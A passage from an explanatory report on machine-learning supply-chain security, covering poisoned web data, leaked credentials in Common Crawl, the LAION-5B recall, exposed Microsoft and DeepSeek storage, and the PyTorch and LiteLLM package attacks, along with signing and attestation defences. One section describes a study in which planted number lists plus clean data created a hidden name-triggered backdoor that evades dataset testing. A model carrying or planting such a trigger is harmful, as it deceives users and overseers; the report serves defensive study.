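Carlini and colleagues found no attacks in 2023, but people have since put deliberately bad text online for AI companies to collect. Some website owners who object to AI training run tools that feed automated visitors an endless maze of generated pages, or text and code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such tools to 564 documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. Comparing these counts with the 250-document figure means little, because the tools aim to waste resources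 or lower quality in general and the documents don't repeat one trigger.

The filters did little to stop this material. Zhang and colleagues checked code samples from one of the tools by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised the share of maze pages that passed filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters check whether a document looks like normal writing or code, so they can pass false statements that are written normally.

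Testing a dataset by training a model on it can miss planted examples too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. A fresh copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

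Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't learn from the planted lists alone whether German goes with the name Michael or with the task of writing numbers, because the two always occur together. Adding clean lists, which have the same task without German, would rule out the task and leave the name. The effect also appeared with old-fashioned bird names and with examples of cheating on tests, though the experiments used small models. If it holds more widely, a maintainer could test a dataset by itself, find nothing wrong and publish it, and a user who then mixed it with clean data, as users often do, would create the backdoor.

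### Working passwords in a web archive

Web archives also preserve secrets that people published by mistake. In *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, Leon (2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes software for finding exposed credentials, searched Common Crawl's December 2024 archive of 2.67 billion pages. Twenty servers split 90,000 compressed files, totaling 400 terabytes, into separate records and ran the company's scanner, TruffleHog, on them. The scanner looks for text that matches the format of a known type of credential, then tries it on the service it belongs to. Leon counted a credential only if the service accepted it.

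The search found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand. Many credentials appeared on more than one page, and one key for a service called WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. Nearly 1,500 of the credentials were keys for the mailing service Mailchimp, which web developers had written into the visible code of their pages. An attacker could use such a key to send fraudulent email in a company's name or copy its data.

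The search doesn't fully support the report's title. DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl, but developers filter the archive first, and Leon searched the unfiltered version, so his count doesn't show how many credentials reached DeepSeek's models. Leon also suspects that models learn from such pages to write passwords directly into code, which is plausible, but the search didn't test it.

Deleting a key from a live page leaves it in the archive and in existing copies of the archive, so the owner has to cancel it, as with the student's token in her published notebook and with credentials in code repositories generally. Truffle Security could not explain this to about 12,000 website owners, many of whom wouldn't have known what a key was, and its messages might have looked like spam. Instead, it contacted the services that had issued the most keys, and together they canceled or replaced several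 thousand. Leon argues that Common Crawl should not have to remove secrets from its archive, because other people put them online.

### The recall of LAION-5B

Images and text can't be canceled the way a key can. The nonprofit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images with captions, from Common Crawl. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* gives a figure of more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them confirmed. In a statement issued on the day of the Stanford report, LAION stressed that its datasets contained only links and that it had filtered them before release (LAION, 2023).

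LAION withdrew the dataset that day and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION could not force them to do so, or even identify them. Carlini and colleagues had recorded at least seven downloads a month of the English part alone, so copies must have existed in many places.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out eight months later. According to *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), two child-protection organizations supplied more than 16 million checksums of known abuse images and links, and Stanford supplied more. LAION compared them with checksums of its own pictures, which it had computed in 2023 because of the research on expired domains, so nobody had to open the bad links to find them. It removed 2,236 links, many of which probably no longer worked.

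Helping people clean their old copies was harder, because a published list of the removed links would have been a directory of illegal images. LAION solved this by also removing tens of millions of other links, mostly ones its filters had scored as probably sexual. Users can compare the old and new lists and delete everything missing from the new one, without learning which few links were illegal. The method works well, but only for people who hear about it and choose to use it.

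Deleting a link from the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it, and Graf and colleagues note that removing bad training data from a model may mean training it again from the beginning. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. The company Runway later removed one well-known generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. This stopped new downloads from Runway's page, but existing copies still worked.

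David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told reporters that collecting images from the whole internet was "something that should have been confined to a research operation." LAION replies that outsiders could find the problem only because the dataset was open, and that they cannot inspect the data behind closed models. Both have a point, since openness made the discovery possible but also meant that the copies could not be recalled. LAION also has a fair complaint about timing. It says it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, when Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the responsible organization first so that it can act before the problem becomes public.

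### Remedies and their cost to replication

Hugging Face has closed one route by which a dataset could directly harm the people who use it. Its datasets library used to run Python scripts that came with datasets to download and arrange the data. These scripts had the same weakness as custom model code, and Zhao and colleagues had found malicious examples. Hugging Face staff disabled the website's preview for datasets with scripts because some people were abusing it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. Version 4.0 of the library then stopped running scripts altogether. Software that processes a dataset can have other weaknesses, and a malicious dataset played a part in the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

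The change also broke older research code. In the thread *raw_datasets = load_dataset("conll2003")*, a user reports that CoNLL-2003, a standard test of whether a program can find names in text, no longer loads. The reply suggests either loading a script-free copy from another account, which requires trusting that the copy is faithful, or installing an older version of the library, which is also the advice in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*. The older version lets the experiment run again, but it can also run malicious scripts. A lasting solution is to convert each old dataset to a plain format, but many of the datasets' authors have moved on to other work.

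Gating a dataset limits who can download it. Users of Re-LAION-5B, for example, must give their affiliation and contact details and accept that the data may contain disturbing material. LAION can then contact them if it has to recall the dataset again. But gating can't stop an approved user from passing on a copy. It also slows replication, because later researchers need an account and permission, which they can't get if the maintainer is no longer around.

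Maintainers who use versioning number each release and keep the old ones, so that a paper can state exactly which data it used. This helps replication but conflicts with recall, because repeating an experiment may require a version that nobody should have. The research version of Re-LAION-5B lacks about 65 million of the original links, and a safer version lacks 176 million. LAION says that removing such a small share has little effect on the dataset's usefulness. That is probably true for training a general image model, but less so for studying the kinds of images that LAION removed. CSET suggests checking the security of the most important shared resources and offering them from a trusted source. This would spare each user the work, but someone would have to pay for it.

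A secure research environment is better than any form of download for data as sensitive as the student's hospital letters. The data stays on a controlled computer system, approved researchers log in to work on it, and staff check anything the researchers take out. Trained models are especially hard to check for passages from the letters. Other groups can repeat the analysis only if they get the same access, and they may have to use less computing power and older software.

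If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, they can end up in training data, and a model may then score well from memory. Organizers can publish only the questions and score submissions on their own server, but then outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes, and nobody can repeat the test if the server shuts down. A developer could also pay people to answer the questions and train on the results. Some organizers therefore keep the questions private too, but to test a closed model they have to send the questions to the company that runs it, which can keep a record of them.

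## Credentials and systems exposed by fast experimentation

The doctoral student pasted her token into a notebook because that was the quickest way to make a download work. Many leaks in machine learning start with a similar shortcut. A researcher may try dozens of ideas in a month and drop most of them, so setting careful access rules for each one seems like wasted effort. The code that survives often still contains these shortcuts when other people copy it, publish it or build a product on it.

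### How research habits create exposure

Anyone who shares a notebook to show its results also shares any key in its code. Research groups often use one long-lived token for everybody, which lets new members start work at once. But a group can't revoke that token without interrupting everyone, and the logs don't show who used it.

Demos can leak credentials even when their developers follow the hosting site's advice. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined public demos on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. These sites generally advise developers to store credentials in the site's settings instead of in the code. On Hugging Face, however, any visitor could read the log of a running public demo, and some demos printed their credentials there. The team's software flagged 936 demos that had followed the advice and might still be leaking. The researchers checked 500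 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 175 among the 936.

Other developers wrote passwords in public code. Wichita State University's demo for helping students choose a major had an administrator's page with the students' submissions, and anyone could read the page's password in the source code. Such mistakes can spread through copying. Replicate left one of its own Hugging Face tokens in an official demo's container, the package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Gu and colleagues found the same token in the containers of 76 other demos.

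*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that computing clusters and model servers are often open to the internet because much of their software assumes it runs on a trusted network, not simply because of carelessness. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, normally accepts connections only from the same machine, but the setup in its instructions for serving several users accepts connections from any network. Ray, which spreads work across many computers, has a control page with no login because its developers expect a firewall to keep strangers out. Attackers have taken over Ray clusters whose owners had not set up a firewall. The paper also cites a survey of 320,102 language-model services reachable from the internet, many of which had no login or encryption.

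Missing logins and detailed logs cause more harm when a prototype becomes a product. A server without a login may be acceptable for three colleagues on a closed network, and detailed logs help them find bugs. If the same server later gets customers, the logs will contain the customers' messages.

### Microsoft's storage link

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published code and models for image recognition on GitHub. The GitHub page included a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage service. The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023 while searching the internet for badly configured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes the other data that the link exposed.

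The link contained a shared access signature, a code that gives access to anyone who has it. Whoever creates the signature chooses how much it covers, what users may do and when it expires. Readers needed only to download some model files, but this link gave them full control of the whole storage account. It was due to expire in October 2021, but the day after the expiry date, someone extended it to October 2051.

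The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Anyone with the link could also have deleted or replaced files. The models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have swapped in versions that ran malicious code on the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page. Neither company reported that anyone had done this, and Microsoft (2023) said the link exposed no customer data.

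Administrators were unlikely to notice the problem in Azure. A user's browser creates this kind of signature, so Azure keeps no record of it, and the account still looks private. Microsoft's scanner for its public repositories had found this link, but the company wrongly classified the finding as a false positive.

Microsoft canceled the link two days after Wiz reported it. The owner can cancel a link of this type only by replacing the account's main key, which breaks every other link made with that key. A new download link appeared on GitHub 13 days after the cancellation, so readers probably couldn't get the models in the meantime. Microsoft also fixed the fault in its scanner and extended GitHub's scanning to flag links with excessive rights or distant expiry dates.

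Microsoft and Wiz disagree about the cause. Microsoft says Azure had no security flaw and users must manage these links properly. Wiz considers account-wide links unsafe for sharing with outsiders because they can last indefinitely and nobody can track them. Wiz's explanation accounts for more of what happened. A researcher created the link by mistake, but the lack of a record helped it stay open for almost three years.

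Microsoft advises setting such links to expire within an hour, which is too short for a download that readers of a paper may want years later. Wiz suggests keeping public files in a separate storage account. This suits research better because a link that covers too much would then expose nothing private. The link would still have to be read-only, or a stranger could replace the models.

### DeepSeek's open database

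The Chinese company DeepSeek unintentionally exposed the database behind its public chatbot, whose app had just reached the top of Apple's App Store in January 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, reports that researchers found the database "within minutes" of starting to look.

Wiz researchers also examined DeepSeek, which had suddenly become popular, to see how well it protected its systems. They listed about 30 of its internet addresses, most of which led to ordinary pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. Two addresses also led to a ClickHouse database, which companies often use to store logs. DeepSeek had left the database reachable from the internet without a password.

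The database held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6. They included users' chats in readable text, keys for other services and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor had full control of the database. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to read other files on the server, but Wiz did not test this.

DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported it. That kept out new visitors, but anyone who had already copied the keys could go on using them unless DeepSeek replaced them. Wiz didn't say in its account whether DeepSeek did so, or whether anyone else had found the database earlier. One of the addresses began with "dev", a common name for a development machine, which is weak evidence that a prototype's settings had survived into the product.

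### How many credentials leak

Four searches give some idea of how common leaked credentials are, though each counts something different. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, searched code from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. Gu and colleagues searched demos. Wiz's *Exposure Report* covers the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* covers public code on GitHub in general.

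| Search | Material | Result | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 3.5 million Kaggle files, 2020–2023 | More than 140 credentials | Different credentials that still worked |
| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 public demos, 2024–2025 | 3,418 credentials in 4,846 demos | Different credentials that a scanner recognized |
| Wiz | GitHub activity of the listed companies and their staff, 2025 | Leaks at 65% of companies | Companies with at least one verified leak |
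| GitGuardian | 1.94 billion public code changes, 2025 | 28.65 million new credentials | Detected credentials, not all of which still worked |

NVIDIA found about one working credential per 25,000 files in a collection of almost 140 gigabytes from Kaggle. The true number of leaks was higher, because the scanner missed canceled keys and any type of key it couldn't test. Many of the files were versions of one another, so the rate per project could be quite different. Kaggle competitions reward speed and accuracy, which may encourage more careless code than a company would put into a product. But NVIDIA also found credentials when it examined the code of more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub.

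The same analysis found that other risky habits were common. The Kaggle files imported pickle directly almost 5,000 times and ONNX, the safer model format, only nine times.

Gu and colleagues found credentials in about one in 200 demos. Most were in source code on Hugging Face, even though the site scans for them. Hundreds more were in containers, which people are less likely to inspect than source code.

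Wiz searched places that ordinary scans often miss, including old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal repositories. One token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a company that Wiz didn't name. The 65% figure covers only listed companies with a presence on GitHub, and one leaked credential was enough to count a company. It therefore can't show how often these companies leak credentials or whether they do worse than other software companies. Almost half of Wiz's warnings never reached the company or got no reply.

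GitGuardian has by far the largest sample, but most of the people in it are not AI researchers. Its count of leaked credentials rose 34% in a year while the number of code changes rose 43%, so leaks per change fell by about 6%. GitGuardian also notes that 54% of the developers active in 2025 published their first code that year. Leaked credentials for AI services rose faster, by 81%, to 1,275,105. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the previous year's GitGuardian count was a vendor's measurement and not a census, and that detecting a credential doesn't show that it worked, and both cautions also apply to the new figures.

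AI coding assistants may have added to the problem for a time. In 2025, 3.2% of code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. For much of the year, the Claude Code changes were also about twice as long as human-written ones, which may explain much of the gap. By December, their leak rate had fallen to about the human level.

Private repositories are more likely to contain credentials than public ones. GitGuardian found credentials in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones, and suggests that developers take less care when they think outsiders can't see their work. Researchers who develop a project privately and publish it with their paper may also publish the project's history, including any credentials in it.

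### Why the habits persist

NVIDIA suspects that researchers put quick experiments first and don't see themselves as targets because they usually aren't running a service for customers. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey in which 30.3% of developers had encountered a credential leak.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who built machine-learning systems or prepared data for them. The interviews focused on attacks against models, such as planted training data, rather than leaked credentials. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of such attacks against models, and only one had put a defense in place. Their courses rarely covered the subject, and some saw security and machine learning as separate fields.

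Incentives and unclear responsibility were also problems. Participants described short deadlines, tight budgets and clients who would not accept a less accurate model. Many didn't know who was responsible for protecting a model, and several assumed it was the security staff's job. Yet one manager said his company's security team had never worked on a project with his own team.

Lack of knowledge is probably a smaller factor in leaked credentials than in attacks on models. Several participants in Mink and colleagues' study had taken company courses on passwords and access to code and data. Someone can know that a key doesn't belong in a notebook and still put it there to meet a deadline, especially if nobody is responsible for checking. The participants were freelancers recruited online, so their answers can show what kinds of obstacles exist but not how common they are.

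In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals about attacks on models. Those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This contrast is fragile with so few people. The p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a result, was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for machine learning, just on either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff. About two-thirds of the professionals expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance.

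In the academic half of the study, 15 students tried to solve two security puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. Afterward, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. But the researchers had advertised for security enthusiasts, and only two of the students listed AI as a specialty. The study suggests that practical exercises can help teach the subject, but it can't show what typical machine-learning students think.

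### Scanning code before upload

Researchers can set a credential scanner, such as the TruffleHog program that Leon used on Common Crawl, to run on their own computers before each commit and block the commit if it finds a key. GitHub's push protection runs a similar check when code arrives and refuses the upload if it finds a key. Blocking a key at either point is far better than finding it later, when someone may have copied it.

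Setting up a scanner takes little work. NVIDIA, for example, ran an unmodified copy of TruffleHog on the Kaggle files. The difficulty comes afterward, when false alarms delay harmless code. A researcher whose upload fails an hour before a deadline may switch the scanner off.

Scanners also miss credentials in new or unusual formats. GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys in public code in 2025 and explains that protection takes time to catch up with new AI companies. Ordinary passwords are even harder to detect because they have no fixed format. A scanner that reads only source code will miss credentials that a demo prints while running.

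Many owners never cancel leaked keys. More than 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Canceling a key breaks every program that uses it, and the owner may not know where all the copies are. On computers infected through a compromised software package, each working credential appeared in about eight places.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

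A program can prove its identity to a central service and receive a temporary token instead of keeping a permanent key in its code. A token that expires within hours limits the damage from a leak, even if nobody notices the leak. Restricting the token, for example to a single dataset, also limits what a thief can do before it expires.

Long experiments make temporary tokens awkward to use. A ten-day training run would need 240 one-hour tokens, and if a renewal failed at night, the run might stop until someone noticed. Somebody also has to maintain the central service and give visiting researchers access to it. Narrow permissions can also cause delays, because a researcher who wants to try a second dataset may have to ask for another token. A laboratory can reduce these problems by automating renewals and letting researchers approve low-risk requests themselves, while keeping stricter rules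 for tokens that can change or delete data.

### Safe defaults and disposable workspaces

Safe defaults protect people who never read the settings. A database could refuse to start without a password, and a storage service could make new links read-only and expire them after a week. Such defaults inconvenience people who want to share something quickly, such as a researcher whose colleague can't open a new notebook server until both have logins. They also do little for the people who need them most if the official instructions tell users to turn the protection off, as Ollama's do for shared use. Gu and colleagues recommend that sites hide a demo's logs from ordinary visitors. This would stop one kind of leak without any work by the developer, but visitors would find it harder to see why a demo had failed.

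Disposable workspaces are temporary computers, usually in the cloud, that a laboratory keeps apart from its main network and deletes after an experiment. Researchers have to install software and copy data for each new workspace, which takes time, and they can lose results they forgot to save. Preinstalling the usual software would save some of that time.

Isolating a workspace doesn't protect keys for outside services. The Kaggle code ran in isolated workspaces, and people still published working credentials for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. NVIDIA suggests that isolation may have made them less careful, because their own systems seemed far away.

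### Security engineers in research teams

Someone has to choose these tools, keep them working and help when they block an experiment. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies promote security advocates within machine-learning teams. Some professionals in Kakkad and colleagues' study wanted companies to hire security experts or have them work with AI teams. An engineer who knows the research can tell which storage account holds patient data and which holds only public images, and set stricter rules for the first. Researchers may also find it easier to report a leaked key to a colleague than to a distant department.

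Neither study tested whether this arrangement reduces leaks, and it is expensive. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study estimated that protecting models properly would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Preventing leaked credentials should cost less, but a university group may not be able to afford even one engineer. Several groups could share one, or a researcher could take on the role part-time, though this would leave the researcher less time for work that leads to papers.

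## Package dependencies, signatures and records of origin

A research group that keeps its keys out of its own code can still have them stolen by code that someone else wrote. Programmers get much of their software as packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that they install with one command. Python users mostly download them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript users from a similar site, npm. Anyone can publish on either site, and PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day.

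The doctoral student might install three packages, one to run her model, one to load the sample letters and one to draw charts. Each needs other packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, so the installer may fetch a hundred packages she never chose. All of them run with her permissions. She also relies on the tools that maintainers use to build and test each package, though those tools never reach her computer. Her model may also build on several people's work, if one person fine-tuned an earlier model and another compressed the result.

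A safe model format doesn't help if the software that reads the file is malicious. In December 2024, attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining software into ultralytics, the package that runs the YOLO image-recognition models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) note in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that the attackers altered the files that download and load models.

### A name that PyTorch had not registered

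PyTorch's maintainers publish a test version every night for people who want the newest features. In December 2022 that version needed a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers kept on their own download site. They had never registered the name on PyPI, so a stranger was able to upload a malicious package there under the same name. The installer checked both sites and chose the PyPI copy.

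People who installed the nightly version of PyTorch on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the stranger's package. The stable version didn't use it. When a program used the package, it collected login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them out. The attack, known as dependency confusion, didn't involve breaking into PyTorch's systems. The maintainers then renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and put an empty placeholder on PyPI under the new name. The stranger still held the old name, so the maintainers had to ask PyPI's security team for ownership of it.

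### The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface, so a computer running it often holds keys for several AI services. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's build process used to scan software for known flaws. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build script always fetched the newest version of Trivy without verifying its checksum. The attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, and when the build process ran it, they obtained a token for publishing on PyPI. On March 24 they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that searched for cloud credentials, login keys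 and database passwords, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the packages after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then there had been more than 119,000 downloads. At the usual rate of about 1,700 a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 installations in that time, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

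Other accounts give a shorter window. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, and Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably better, because it runs the site and published a timeline. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed during a period of more than five hours. None of these download counts gives the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

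Many people received LiteLLM without choosing it. According to the count Willison cites, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container was safe because its maintainers had pinned every package in it to a specific version. Mercor, an AI hiring company, confirmed a security incident linked to the malicious packages and hired outside investigators, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

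### The second attack, in October

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and began signing its containers. It also planned to let users verify independently that a release came from LiteLLM. In October, an attacker took over the new process and used it to make a malicious release.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that someone at the company published by mistake on May 27. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal tool. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody canceled the master key. On October 10 the attacker used it to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. They used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

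A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the original rule anyway. Relaxing the rule mainly made the attack harder to notice.

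The malicious version was uploaded at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had frozen the PyPI release by 13:23. The containers stayed available for almost another hour because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran every time Python started, even for programs that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

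### Account names that change hands

A model hub identifies a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes or renames the account, someone else may be able to register the old account name and upload a different model under the same full name. Any script or tutorial that still uses that name will then fetch the new model. The image datasets have a similar problem with expired domains.

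In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned account names on Hugging Face. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered models from those accounts. When the team deployed its replacement models on those services, its code ran on the machines serving them. Renamed accounts can be harder to spot than deleted ones, because Hugging Face forwards requests from the old address to the new one until somebody claims the old name.

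Siddiq and colleagues describe other ways to redirect a user. An attacker can copy a harmless model, add malicious code and offer it from another account as an improved version. An attacker can also hijack a trusted account, or tamper with a mirror or a stored copy while the original page still looks clean. A user can guard against several of these attacks by requesting an exact version of a repository by its commit hash, an identifier computed from the contents. If someone else has put a different repository in its place, that repository won't contain the requested version and the download will fail.

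### How flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched other people's projects for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026.

| Where the team looked | Flagged models found there | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly containers |
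| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Public demos on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 demos |

The sentiment classifier distilbert-student appeared in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 demos. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of those had switched to safetensors, and the rest kept the older file format that had caused the original warning. Across the study, 43 of the 419 derived models had warnings of their own, though most of those derived from distilbert-student had never been scanned.

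These figures show how rarely warnings reach a model's users, but not how many projects contain malware, since most files that scanners flag are harmless. The model named most often was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The search could also miss projects, because it found only names written out in full in public code.

The team then looked at how 817 of the repositories used the models. It found no code that checked who had made a model or whether the file had changed. Any conditions in the code before loading only decided practical matters, such as which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk. The team judged that 553 of the 554 loading steps it assessed lacked the relevant protection. This count is probably too high, because the team treated PyTorch's loader as unprotected unless the code explicitly requested weights-only loading, which recent versions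 apply by default.

### How to sign a model

A digital signature lets a user check who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models. It works with Sigstore, a free public signing service, as follows:

1. The signing program computes a checksum for every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and any Python code.
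2. It puts the file names and checksums in a single list. Changing or renaming any file would make the list wrong.
3. The signer logs in to Sigstore through an existing account, for instance with Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties a newly made key to that identity.
4. The program signs the list with the key and then discards the key, so there is nothing for a thief to steal later.
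5. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log from which nobody can quietly delete an entry. The log also shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
6. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It confirms that the signer is the one the user expected, then recomputes the checksums and compares them with the list.

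The signature goes in a separate file, so developers don't have to change their model formats. The program needs little computing time. At one gigabyte a second, it could read all 56 gigabytes of the Qwen model in just under a minute. Signers who don't want their email address in a permanent public log can use their own key or certificate, but then they have to protect it.

The user has to supply the expected identity in the last step, and this is easy to get wrong. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account, and the signature will be valid. A program that accepts any valid signature would load the model.

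### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a particular identity signed these exact files. Signatures would have helped with Microsoft's storage link, which let any visitor replace the models that readers were downloading, since a replacement would not have matched Microsoft's signature. Signatures would also expose most takeovers of abandoned account names, because the new owner of the name can't log in as the old signer. The exception is a signer whose email address used a domain that has since expired, because whoever buys the domain can receive the signer's mail.

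A signature does not show that a model is harmless or that its maker was careful. A developer who unknowingly trained on planted documents would sign a model containing the backdoor. In October, LiteLLM's own process "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The company has since replaced its signing key and, from November 15, stopped keeping a permanent one. These changes protect against key theft, but the October attacker got the file signed by controlling the release process.

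When someone compresses a model or changes its format, every checksum for the weights also changes, and the original maker's signature no longer applies. The converter can sign the new files, but that signature only proves which account made them. If the doctoral student has never heard of the account, she has little reason to trust the files. This matters because converted copies can be far more popular than the originals.

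NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalog since 2025, using OpenSSF's method. Few users seem to check such signatures, since the code that Nguyen and colleagues examined contained no origin checks. Developers gain little by signing models if loading libraries don't check signatures automatically, and library maintainers have little reason to add the check while few models are signed. A large hub could solve both problems by signing uploads from verified organizations and having its own loading software reject files that don't match their signatures.

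### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement from the service that built a piece of software. It records the source repository and version, and the checksum of the result. SLSA, a widely used set of standards, grades how well the service protects this record. At Build Level 3, the service must isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the steps that the project's developers control.

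PyPI recommends a related system called Trusted Publishers, in which the build service receives a short-lived token for each release. Users can then notice a release that didn't come through the normal process. In March, the LiteLLM attackers uploaded their files with a stolen token, so the files could not have carried an attestation from the build service. A user who required an attestation would have rejected the files. But this check works only when a project already attests every release, and LiteLLM began adding attestations after the attack.

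Attestations did not stop an attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They had taken over TanStack's own build process, so the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. An attestation confirms which process made a file, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended," according to the security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

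An attestation for a trained model could list the dataset and the training code. Outsiders can check such a record for most software by rebuilding it, but few could afford to repeat the training of a large model.

### Component inventories

A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists every package in a program with its version. It helps an organization find out quickly whether an attack has reached it, though it can't prevent one. In March, LiteLLM gave users community-written scripts that searched the logs of every automated job from the day of the attack for the two bad version numbers. An organization with a current inventory could have looked them up there instead. The inventory has to cover temporary build machines as well, because an attacker can steal a credential from a machine that exists for only ten minutes.

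Inventories for AI systems also list models and datasets. They are harder to make because a fine-tuned model's link to its base model is usually recorded only in a label, which the uploader may leave out. Nguyen and colleagues consider these inventories immature and propose publishing standard, machine-readable warnings about unsafe models, so that a hub could attach a warning to every model derived from the flagged one.

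### Pinned versions and constant upgrading

Pinning means keeping each dependency at an exact version. A lock file pins every package, including those that other packages bring in, and stores a checksum for each. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many Python users rely on for pinning, records versions but no checksums. Installing from a lock file made before the two malicious releases of LiteLLM would have avoided both. A lock file also helps replication, because another group can rerun an experiment with the same software.

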